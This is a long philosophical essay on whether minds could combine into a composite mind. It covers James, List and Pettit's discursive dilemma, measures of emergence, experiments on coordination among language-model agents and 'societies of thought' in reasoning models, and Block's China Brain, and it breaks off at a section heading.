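# Digital Minds Made of Other Minds: Emergence, Integration and What a Composite Mind Would Require

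## What it would mean for a mind to be made of minds

A composite mind is a mind whose working parts are themselves minds. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether one could exist. The most familiar example in that argument comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Twelve men each learn one word of a twelve-word sentence, stand in a row or crowd together, and concentrate on their own words as hard as they can. None of them thinks the whole sentence, and James held that no thirteenth consciousness does either. He quoted an earlier example from the philosopher Franz Brentano, in which a blind man and a deaf man can't compare sounds with colours, alone or as a pair, even if they live together or their bodies have grown together.

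James was arguing against the "mind-stuff" theory, popular among evolutionary thinkers of his day, which held that complex mental states are sums of simpler ones. He argued that if a hundred feelings were packed together, each would remain exactly the feeling it was, unaware of the rest. If a feeling belonging to the whole group did arise, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The hundred might trigger it, by some law of nature, but it would not consist of them. His argument rested on a general claim that things combine only by acting jointly on something else. Muscle fibres add up their pulls because they share a tendon. Water is hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new arrangement, and its new properties are the effects that the atoms, so arranged, have on our senses and on other substances. Feelings have nothing comparable to act on, unless one brings in a soul, an idea that James thought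 respectable but left out of his psychology.

In a footnote, James protested that he had never denied that a higher mental state may emerge under the right conditions. He denied only that the higher state is the same thing as the lower ones added up. So his argument from the twelve men, if it works, rules out one account of how a composite mind would relate to its parts, but leaves open whether a new mind might appear alongside them.

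The men also have no link to one another beyond standing close together, and James's own chapter contains evidence that links matter. He observed that cutting the paths between a man's auditory centre and the rest of his cortex disconnects the words he hears from the rest of his ideas. James used this against the mind-stuff theory, asking why a cut in the nerves should affect units of feeling, but it also suggests that one consciousness takes in two things only where the right physical connection exists. If the twelve men talked, each would soon know the sentence, but there would still be no thirteenth thinker. The case doesn't show whether a closer link than talk would produce one.

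Nineteen years later James changed his mind. His lecture *The Compounding of Consciousness* (1909) repeats that twelve thoughts of a word each are not one thought of the sentence. It then describes three ways out: bring back souls, give up the "logic of identity" on which the argument rests, or accept that life is irrational. Encouraged by the French philosopher Henri Bergson, James gave up the logic, "fairly, squarely, and irrevocably". This is weak support for composite minds, because he had found no mistake in his earlier reasoning. He gave up the logic because he could not accept its result, a universe broken into disconnected pieces. Anyone who wants to defend composite minds and keep ordinary logic still has to answer his 1890 argument.

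Most philosophers seem to have kept James's earlier view that minds can't combine. Leidenhag, in a review of *Combining Minds*, a 2019 book by the philosopher Luke Roelofs, calls this view an "almost universal orthodoxy" in Western philosophy of mind. In *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, Roelofs recalls looking for the reasons for this view and finding that people often assumed it in passing but rarely stated it. Roelofs also found that people had very different ideas of what combining would be, so some of the disagreement is over words.

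### Minds, experiences and working parts

A mind here means a system that has beliefs (or states that do the job of beliefs), has aims, and can act on them. This is close to the definition of an agent in *What is it like to be a group agent?* by the philosopher Christian List (2015). An agent has states that represent how it takes the world to be, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and a capacity to act to make the two match. People, cats and bats qualify, and so can robots. A thermostat might also qualify, with its "belief" about the room's temperature and its "desire" for a different one, but List notes that we gain nothing by describing it this way, because a plain mechanical explanation is available.

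That definition does not include phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a phrase that comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a chair. People also use "consciousness" more loosely to mean being aware of a fact and able to report or act on it. List distinguishes the two because a system might have this awareness without experience. He finds no contradiction in the idea of a creature that functions exactly as a person does and feels nothing. Here "consciousness" without an adjective means experience.

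Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief, an aim or a pain because of what it does. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that leads a creature to pull away, complain and want the state to end, so any state that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. Someone can be a functionalist about beliefs and aims without being one about experiences. List, for example, gives a functionalist definition of an agent but holds that a description of functions leaves out what experience is like.

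A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether it was copied from a brain or built from scratch. Functionalism allows for such minds. Whether they could also have experiences is more contested, and writers who want to address other questions often assume at the start that they could. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) makes this assumption openly.

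A component mind is a mind that is a working part of a larger system. For a composite mind, the parts must be minds and their activity must help make up the thinking of the whole. Containing conscious beings is not enough. The solar system contains conscious brains, but few people would say that it is conscious itself, a contrast that Roelofs draws in the series of posts that includes *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*. A person with a sentient parasite also contains a second conscious being, but doesn't think by means of it. In *Containing Multitudes*, Evnine (2005) sets two similar conditions for a "group person": the group must show the marks of a person, and its members must be persons or relevantly like persons. He adds that it is hard to see how anything could meet both at once.

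### Why an ordinary brain is not a clear example

The brain shows that a mind can have a vast number of parts that are not minds, but it is not evidence that minds can be parts of a larger mind. Its billions of living cells respond to signals from one another and together produce a mind, yet few people count a neuron as a mind. One could say that a neuron "believes" its inputs have passed a threshold and "wants" to fire, but List's remark about the thermostat would apply again, because the electrical and chemical account already explains what the cell does.

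James also considered an alternative that he called multiple monadism, in which every brain cell has a private consciousness and the one each of us knows belongs to a single central, "pontifical" cell on which all the others act. This avoids the problem of how separate consciousnesses could add up to one, since the other cells' effects combine in the central cell. James set the theory aside because anatomy reveals no such cell, and because cells are made of molecules and molecules of atoms, so the same reasoning would have to continue down to the atom. Even if the theory were true, it would not describe a composite mind, because the pontifical cell's consciousness would be one among billions, better informed than the others but not made of them.

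Panpsychists hold that consciousness is everywhere in nature, even in single particles, and on most versions of their view a brain is a conscious whole with conscious parts. In a review of *Combining Minds*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) reports Roelofs's guess that being an electron might feel like a bare sense of "something" out there, with a push towards or away from it. Such an experience is hardly a belief, let alone a plan, so a brain made of such particles would have conscious parts that fall well short of being minds in the sense above. Schwitzgebel finds panpsychism too implausible to accept without an airtight proof, though he thinks it reasonable to give it a little credence. Larger pieces of brain are better candidates for being minds, especially the two hemispheres in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between them.

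Digital minds could each be complete before anyone joined them, able to run alone and to say what they believed. Their status as minds would not be in doubt in the way a neuron's is, but it would be an open question what joining them produces.

### Four things that linking minds could produce

The first possibility is that the minds form a society but no further mind. List's example of a mere collection is the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at the same time, but even people who cooperate closely may form only a society. Two friends carrying a piano downstairs share a plan and adjust to each other, yet the two friends' own beliefs and intentions are enough to explain how the piano gets down, without a third mind. Courts and companies are harder to classify because List and many others consider them group agents, with beliefs and aims of their own but perhaps no experiences.

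Linking might instead produce a nested mind, in which both the whole and its parts are conscious. Roelofs, in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, borrows Schwitzgebel's imagined case of the Antarean Antheads. These aliens look like elephants and converse very well. Each has a swarm of tiny insects instead of a brain. Every insect is dimly conscious, and their wriggling and scent signals steer the big body much as neurons steer ours. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be grossly implausible to conclude, on discovering the insects, that we had never been talking to anyone conscious, and Roelofs finds this very convincing. The case is only as strong as that reaction, and it stipulates that the insects are conscious. Some theorists reject nesting. Integrated information theory, for example, has an "exclusion postulate" that allows consciousness at only one of the overlapping levels.

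Roelofs also distinguishes nesting from a stronger claim that people tend to confuse with it, namely that a whole's experiences are built out of its parts' experiences. Knowing that a whole has conscious parts doesn't tell us how its experiences relate to theirs, as the sentient parasite shows. The Anthead would be a nested mind whether its enjoyment of a conversation was built out of what the insects feel or was something new that their activity brings about, like James's hundred-and-first feeling.

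In fusion, the original minds join into one and stop existing as separate minds. Schwitzgebel describes a slow version, simplified from Roelofs's book. Someone connects two minds in arbitrarily small steps until, months later, there is a single integrated mind, perhaps indistinguishable from an ordinary one down to the last molecule. The puzzle is when the two minds became one. If it happened at a single step, a tiny change in the wiring turned two minds into one. If it happened gradually, then for a while the number of minds was neither one nor two, and we have no settled way of thinking about that. By the definition above, the result is an ordinary mind rather than a composite one, because no minds remain among its parts.

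The last possibility is partial overlap, where two subjects share some experiences but, unlike in nesting, neither contains the other. For example, two people's brains might share the patch of tissue that handles smell, so that both people smell the coffee when somebody makes it. This is overlap only if they both have a single experience, rather than two that are exactly alike. Schwitzgebel compares this to colleagues who take "the same car" to work, which could mean that they each drive a 2009 Honda Accord or that they ride together in one. Most of us assume that two subjects can never share a single experience the way colleagues can share a single car. Roelofs replies that we assume this because we think only about subjects who have no parts in common, and that the assumption is no longer compelling once we picture two who share a region of brain. Schwitzgebel finds this reply plausible.

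### A thousand minds and a dial

One imagined case can be used to compare all four results. In it, an adjustable link connects a thousand complete digital minds, each with its own memories, opinions and projects, and each able to run without the others. At the lowest setting, they send each other text messages. At higher settings, they exchange images, recordings and whole memories. At the highest setting, direct access to one another's internal states replaces messages, so what one mind sees or decides is immediately available to the others for planning.

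If a thousand minds form a society, there are still a thousand minds. If they are nested within a larger mind, there would be a thousand and one, and if they fuse completely, there would be one. If they partly overlap, there might still be a thousand, but because they share some experiences, the total number of distinct experiences would be smaller than the sum of each mind's experiences.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss a similar case, modelled on a science fiction novel by Ann Leckie. Two hundred robots on a planet's surface are in constant contact with a computer in orbit, and each machine does much of its own processing. If the signals carry little information and the receiver has to interpret each one before it affects anything, the system contains 201 minds. If the signals are so fast and rich in information that it hardly matters whether a given bit of thinking happens in a robot or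 in orbit, the whole system is one mind.

Most of the paper is about the settings in between. If sixteen robots judge a field of flowers to be 50% blue and four judge it to be 70% blue, the computer might adopt the majority view, or it might send the weighted average, 54%, back to the robots, some of which will then revise what they first saw. Action can work similarly, with a robot following whichever plan is stronger, its own or the computer's. A robot whose plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4 would pick that flower even if the computer planned for it to pick another with a strength of 2.6. It is hard to say whether this is a group conferring or one mind reaching a decision, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that at some settings there is no fact about how many minds there are. Their argument assumes that connectivity determines the number of minds. Philosophers who think that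 a subject of experience either exists or doesn't, with nothing in between, will insist that there is an exact number at every setting, even if no one could discover it.

The dial also shows why Evnine's two conditions are hard to meet together. Turning it up makes the whole look more like a mind, because its information and plans fit together better, but it also makes each of the thousand look less like a mind in its own right, because less of what it believes or decides is its own. A composite mind would need a setting, or a cleverer design of the link, that makes the whole a mind while the parts remain minds.

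However closely the minds are integrated, we can ask whether the whole has beliefs and aims of its own, and whether it has experiences. The answers need not change together as integration increases. At the lowest level, a thousand minds that exchange only text could hold votes, keep records and carry out a policy for years, and that may be enough for the whole to count as having beliefs and aims, as a company does. It is also conceivable that the whole would have no experiences even at the highest level, where every internal state is open to every mind.

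## Emergence: when a group has properties its members lack

A thousand minds that exchange only text might settle on a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. If the policy really belongs to the group, the group has a property its members lack, which philosophers call emergent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes an emergent property as one that depends on a thing's parts but has some autonomy from them. A property is not emergent just because the whole has it and the parts do not. A crowd weighs more than anyone in it, and *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers 2002) gives the examples of file cabinets and decks of cards, which also have properties that none of their parts have. It is harder to say how much autonomy a property can have while still depending on the parts, and there are two main answers.

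### Weak emergence

Chalmers calls a property weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, but still deducible in principle. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines the term more strictly, for systems whose parts change over time according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and seeing whether the state appears.

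His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Five living cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which cycles through four shapes and ends up one cell further along a diagonal. The glider moves across the grid even though each cell stays in place. Another arrangement of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads unpredictably and produces gliders as it goes. Nobody knew a shortcut for working out whether it would grow forever, so people had to run it to find out that its growth stops after 1,103 steps.

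Bedau argues that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to work through every step of the simulation, though it would do so faster. The need for simulation therefore has nothing to do with human limitations. Chalmers considers weak emergence partly psychological, because what counts as unexpected depends on the observer. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, keeps Bedau's definition but adds that the large-scale state must be compressible, meaning that one can describe it more briefly than by listing every part. Without this condition, a system that produced random-looking static could count as weakly emergent just because nobody could predict the static without running the system.

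If a composite mind's beliefs and aims are weakly emergent, then the member minds, their links and their circumstances fully determine what the whole believes and wants. We might have to run all the member minds to find out what they would decide, but we would not need a new law of nature to explain the decision. Anyone who copied the members and their links, and started the copies in the same state, would also have copied the composite mind.

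Groups of animals have weakly emergent properties. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), which summarises a Santa Fe Institute workshop, reports the biologist Jessica Flack's account of how monkeys work out who is strongest. Each monkey has seen only some of the fights in its group, and visibly signals submission to the monkeys it thinks are stronger. Together, these signals give a more accurate ranking than any one monkey could produce, and the monkeys at the top can then break up other monkeys' fights with more confidence. The group therefore has information that no member has, but this doesn't show that it has aims, which it would need to be a mind.

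### Strong emergence

Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. One reason is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains apparently could not deduce what it is like to see red. Another is that we can coherently describe a world physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything. If facts about experience don't follow from physical facts, something else has to connect the two, and Chalmers proposes basic "psychophysical laws" that cannot be derived from physics. He still expects a perfect duplicate of a conscious brain to be conscious, because the same laws would apply to it.

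William James allowed for something like this in 1890, when he granted that a hundred feelings might trigger a hundred-and-first by some law of nature. If a composite mind's experience were strongly emergent, someone who knew every physical fact about the thousand minds and their link still couldn't deduce whether the whole felt anything. They would also need to know the psychophysical law and whether it applies to networks of this kind. Chalmers holds that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest, including the facts of economics. On this view, the being could deduce the group's policy, while any experience the group had would already be among the facts about consciousness it was given.

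Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He attacks the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, in which a whole can influence its parts directly, and this influence does not come from the parts' own activity. Bedau complains that defenders of the idea kept citing the same work by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of it about twenty-five years old, which suggested to him that no active research programme used it. This is a fair complaint about emergent behaviour, but Chalmers distinguishes such behaviour from emergent qualities. He thinks consciousness is an emergent quality and leaves open whether there is any emergent behaviour, though he suggests quantum mechanics as the most likely place to find it.

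In a digital group whose computers work as designed, each member's next state follows from its program, its present state, the messages that reach it and any random numbers the program draws. This leaves nothing for an irreducible influence from the group to determine. Any strongly emergent experience in such a system would therefore seem to make no difference to what the system does, which Chalmers calls the "epiphenomenalist" picture. The group would vote and report on itself in exactly the same way with or without the experience, so we could not tell from its behaviour whether the experience was present. Physicalists who reject Chalmers's two arguments avoid this result, because they think experience follows from the physical facts, as everything else does.

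### The discursive dilemma

The best-known argument that a group can have its own beliefs and aims comes from voting. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether to launch a rocket, and should launch only if the rocket is ready (P) and the weather is good (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
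| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is perfectly consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q".

The problem first came up in law. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, repeats a case in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. The judges order a retrial by two to one if they vote on the retrial itself, but if they vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail by two to one and there is no retrial. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit uses the broader name "discursive dilemma" because the same problem can arise for any group that needs its judgments on connected questions to be consistent.

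Switching from majority voting to another rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent results if it meets three conditions. The rule must work for any consistent views the members might hold, count all members equally, and decide each proposition only from the members' judgments on it, using the same method for every proposition.

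Here is the proof for the launch panel. Under these conditions, the panel's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Suppose the panel accepts any proposition that exactly two members accept. Then it accepts P and Q separately, so it must accept "P and Q". But two members also accept the denial of "P and Q", so the panel must accept that as well, and it contradicts itself. Now suppose the panel rejects any proposition that exactly two members accept. Then it rejects P, so it must accept the denial of P, which only one member accepts. One member is therefore enough, and since one member accepts "P and Q", the panel accepts "P and Q" while rejecting P.

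A group that wants consistent views has to give up one of the conditions. It can, for example, vote only on P and Q and derive its answer on "P and Q" from the results. The panel then launches the rocket, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. With three requirements instead of two, a panel could launch against the judgment of every member. If each member doubts a different requirement, each requirement passes by two to one, but no member believes that all three hold.

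List and Pettit take this as evidence that such a group has attitudes of its own. Its view about launching is not the majority's, and sometimes no member holds it. The group holds it because it needs to stay consistent with what it has already accepted. Anyone trying to predict the panel's decision would therefore do better to look at its earlier rulings than to ask the members whether they favour a launch.

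One objection is that the members' attitudes still explain everything. The panel's view on "P and Q" depends on what the members think about P and about Q, and on a procedure that people chose and carry out, even though it doesn't depend on what they think about "P and Q". Talking about the group's mind can also hide why the group reached its verdict. Suppose the second member, who believes that the rocket is ready but the weather is bad, realises that the panel is about to launch. She can stop it by voting against P, which then fails by two to one. If we treat the panel as a single mind, we see only that it doubts the rocket, and miss that she voted against her own belief to prevent the launch.

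I think this objection shows that group attitudes are at most weakly emergent, which List and Pettit can accept.

They need only show that a description of the group explains things that a description of its members leaves out. Bedau argues in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that weakly emergent patterns can have this explanatory autonomy. For example, a company might keep a policy of not making weapons even after all its staff have been replaced. A record of who voted for the policy explains how it began, but the company would probably have kept it with many other combinations of employees. In the case of the scheming panel member, the individual level explains more, so which level explains more may differ from group to group.

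Evidence can partly address the dispute. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* sets out a test using the United States Supreme Court. Sometimes the Court's decision states premises that only a minority of the justices support, while a majority supports a different rationale. If judges in later cases gave the stated premises and the majority's rationale equal weight as precedent, that would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own, whereas giving the majority's rationale more weight would favour reducing the Court to its members. Equal weight would not be conclusive, though, because later judges might just follow whatever the Court wrote down out of habit.

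### Measuring emergence in bits

Other researchers have tried to measure emergence directly, in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues use a measure called effective information. It is the amount by which knowing a system's starting state reduces uncertainty about its next state, when the system is started in each possible state equally often. Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a chance of one-third each. From D, it always stays in D. If we start it in each state equally often, all four states are equally likely one step later, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing that it started in D removes all of this uncertainty, but knowing that it started in A, B or C leaves three equally likely next states, an uncertainty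 of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is three-quarters of that, about 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 bits minus this average, or about 0.81 bits.

If we treat A, B and C as a single state, X, then X always leads to X and D always leads to D. If we start the system in X and D equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. So the coarse description has 1 bit of effective information, which is more than the fine one has. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

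The two calculations assume different starting probabilities. At the fine level, the system starts in A, B or C three-quarters of the time, while at the coarse level it starts in X only half the time. If X also gets a probability of three-quarters, the result is 0.81 bits again, so the whole gain comes from changing the probabilities. A defender could reply that someone who can only choose between X and D has no reason to favour X. But then the gain seems to depend on the choices open to the experimenter as much as on the system. Either way, the coarse description follows entirely from the fine one, so the emergence is weak.

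Another measure, synergy, is the information about an outcome that several sources provide together but none provides alone. In the standard example, XOR (or "exclusive or"), a lamp lights up if exactly one of two tossed coins lands heads. Seeing one coin tells us nothing about the lamp, which is still equally likely to be on or off. Seeing both tells us whether the lamp is on, which is 1 bit of information, all of it synergy. The opposite is redundancy. If we glue the coins together so that they always match, and the lamp lights up for heads, either coin gives us the full bit and the other adds nothing.

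XOR also shows that synergy may mean little. Chalmers mentions it as a case where the properties of the whole are an obvious consequence of its parts, yet this trivial device can have as much synergy as its single bit of output allows. Synergy is also hard to measure. A common shortcut is to take the information in the whole and subtract the information in each part. For the glued coins, that gives 1 − 2 = −1, and in a larger system such redundancy can hide real synergy. Researchers also disagree on how to define redundancy, and the choice affects how much synergy they find. Before using these measures on groups of AI agents, Riedl (2025) warns in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* that short records of behaviour tend to make estimates of information too high.

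### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl wanted to know when a group of language-model agents is an integrated collective rather than a mere collection. In the main experiment, ten agents, each a separate running copy of GPT-4.1 (released by OpenAI in April 2025), played a guessing game that psychologists had already tried on people. In each round, every agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

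Agents that all reason alike will usually fail. If all ten guess the same number each time, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 137. Some of them have to guess differently from the rest without communicating. They are less connected than the thousand minds at the dial's lowest setting, where the minds could send text messages.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

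One test measured how well a group's error in one round predicted its error in the next, and compared this with the sum of what the agents' separate guesses predicted. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the usual 5% threshold, no more than expected by chance. The evidence for emergence came from pooling the groups. The combined result was highly significant, and the typical corrected score was above zero in every condition. This looks like a small tendency across many groups, and it would be hard to identify particular groups that clearly had it.

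Riedl also tested for synergy between pairs of agents and found it in about 32% of groups. The share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and only 18% with the added instruction. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only with the added instruction, and even then no better than those of the best pair among them. Agents given this instruction also differed from one another more consistently than agents in the other conditions.

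Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere aggregate into a "higher-order" collective, but the evidence is mixed. The groups he considers most collective showed the least synergy between pairs and did no better at the game. They had also been told to complement one another, so it is not very surprising that they did. Across the experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a good team needs shared goals as well as different contributions. The evidence that the instruction improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

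Some results also change with the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that never coordinate, only the groups with the added instruction showed synergy between pairs. When he kept the three categories but corrected only for steady trends over time, only those groups did not show it. Riedl acknowledges that synergy is difficult to establish, that the study used a single task and that measures limited to pairs will miss synergy among larger numbers of agents.

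Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, succeeded in 5.5% to 14% of games, while groups of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% to 75%. Agents running on Qwen3, an Alibaba model, often got stuck reasoning endlessly about why 8 was too low and 9 too high, when the explanation was that the other agents had changed their guesses. He had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

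### A society inside one model

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, claim that a single reasoning model already contains a society. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They see this working as a conversation among distinct perspectives that "argue, question, verify, and reconcile". They expect future intelligence to grow in a similar way, like a city rather than one giant mind.

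The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The study used another AI model as a judge to compare the written reasoning of reasoning models and ordinary models on 8,262 problems. After allowing for length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to pose a question and then answer it. It was also about 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge found seven perspectives in its reasoning. One proposed new phrasings, and another objected that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original. The judge found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

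Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they located a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model by rewarding only correct answers and formatting. As it improved, it asked and answered more of its own questions and voiced more disagreement.

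This is good evidence that arguing back and forth can help a model reason, at least in small models on puzzles like these. It doesn't settle whether the perspectives are minds. The perspective that objected to "deep-seated" has some of what a mind needs. It seems to hold a view about the original sentence and to want the new one to stay faithful, and its objection affects the result. But all seven perspectives come from the same model and write in the same transcript, and there is no evidence that any of them could run without the others or remember anything the others don't.

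It is also unclear whether there are seven separate speakers. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true number (a correlation of 0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that the judge would count only one when a single person argues with herself. Someone who writes "the salary is low, but I'd learn a lot" expresses two perspectives but is still one person. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the working is a discussion among a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

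Riedl's agents are better candidates for component minds than perspectives inside a single transcript. They are copies of one model, but each has its own instructions and record of guesses, and each could play without the others. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. Those copies would be separate in the same way while they worked. A perspective inside a single transcript would be a stronger candidate if it lasted from one problem to the next, held information that the others lacked and could be removed while the others carried on.

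### What a group can believe and be aware of

List accepts group agents because some of our best theories in social science treat groups as agents, a reason that does not depend on measuring synergy. Economists, for example, explain the behaviour of firms by treating each firm as a rational agent with its own goals. If we should generally believe in the things our best theories refer to, we should believe in group agents too, at least until better theories do without them. The argument therefore depends on the strength of those theories, and if economists could explain firms better by describing the strategies of individual managers, the reason for believing in the firm as an agent would weaken. As things stand, though, the argument supports a real group level of explanation, and weak emergence shows how such a level could exist without new laws of nature.

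By this standard, Riedl's groups probably don't qualify, since we can explain a round of guessing by describing ten agents and the feedback they receive. The thousand minds would have a much better claim if they corrected deviations from their policy and continued as members came and went.

List thinks such a group can be aware of things, in a sense that does not require experience. We can sensibly ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation, or whether a company hit by a scandal is paying attention to it. A group takes in information through its members and procedures, much as a person does through the senses, and it can miss things as people miss sounds outside their hearing range.

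None of this settles whether a group has experiences. A 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, cited by List, found that people were much less willing to attribute conscious feelings than intentions to groups, though List also cites later work suggesting that this intuition varies between cultures. List tentatively argues from integrated information theory that groups have no experiences. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of consciousness, because much simpler systems also have it, including models of how behaviour spreads through a population.

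## The functionalist case that a system of minds could be conscious

A group can have beliefs and aims without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. The main argument that a group could also have experiences starts from what makes a brain conscious. It has three premises:

1. A brain is conscious because of its organisation: what each part does and how it affects the others. The material matters only because it lets the parts do these things.
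2. Minds could have the same organisation, with each mind doing the job of some part of a brain.
3. A part that is itself conscious can still do this job in a conscious whole.

If all of these are true, a system of minds with the organisation of a brain would have experiences of its own, in addition to whatever its members feel.

The claim about organisation is functionalism applied to experience, so someone who is a functionalist only about beliefs and aims can reject it. But the claim doesn't require experience to be nothing more than organisation. Chalmers thinks basic laws connect experience to physical systems, and if those laws depend on how a system is organised, the argument works just as well. One way to defend the claim is to imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work.

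### A nation connected by radio

The philosopher Ned Block devised the most famous example of a system of minds with a brain's organisation, and he thought it refuted functionalism. His 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism* attacks the version on which a mind is defined by a "machine table", a list of rules of the form "if you are in this state and receive this input, produce this output and go into that state". In the part reprinted as *The China Brain*, he imagines a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head. Inside the head, lights show what the sense organs are picking up, buttons work the muscles, and a crowd of little men carry out your machine table. Each man follows one rule. For example, one man waits until the card on the wall reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M".

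Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, about a billion people at the time. Each person has a two-way radio, and satellites that everyone can see display the current state in place of the card. For an hour, the nation runs the artificial body, which does whatever you would have done. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. If there isn't, it has your organisation without your experiences, and functionalism about experience is false. He doesn't think it matters that a billion people with radios would be very slow. He points out that we might meet intelligent aliens who seemed almost motionless until we sped up a film of them.

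People often retell Block's story with each citizen playing one neuron. In Block's own version, the satellites show one state at a time, and only the citizen whose rule matches that state does anything. The nation reproduces what you would do in each situation, but it has nothing like the signaling among billions of neurons that are active together. Someone could therefore reasonably deny experience to Block's nation and still grant it to a nation whose citizens each play a neuron.

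The two versions also need very different numbers of people. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) describes a reply to Block by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that a machine table complex enough for a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men (a one followed by thirty million zeros). The table needs rules for every state of the whole system, and even a hundred million parts that are each on or off have roughly that many combined states. If nobody can picture such a crowd, our feeling that it would have no experiences may be weak evidence. Block can reply that he only needs the crowd to be possible in principle. But a nation in which each person plays one neuron of a human brain would need only about a hundred billion people, which is more than are alive today but still imaginable.

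Block admits that intuitions about such cases are suspect. No mechanism looks capable of experience, and a lump of quivering grey tissue looks no more capable of it than a crowd of little men. He thinks brains have an advantage because we know that we have brains and experiences, but we don't know that the nation has experiences. He adds that the nation was designed to imitate you. If its body screams, the best explanation is that you would have screamed, so the scream is not evidence of pain. These points weaken the evidence that the nation feels anything, but don't show that it feels nothing. The point about imitation also wouldn't apply to a system that evolved its behaviour without copying anyone.

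Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Block finds absurd. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, lists William Lycan, D. H. M. Brooks and Bryce Huebner among those who think a group organised in the right way could be conscious, though they don't claim that any existing group is. Brooks imagined a "Brain City" whose inhabitants copy the full neuronal structure of a brain.

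One reason to accept the conclusion is that it is hard to say what the group lacks. Block and the philosopher John Searle suggest that consciousness needs something like human biology. But they don't insist on neurons, and Schwitzgebel suspects this is because common sense would count intelligent Martians as conscious whatever they had inside. Block and Searle then have to say which feature of neurons matters, and Schwitzgebel complains that they leave this to future science.

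### Whether people really find group feelings absurd

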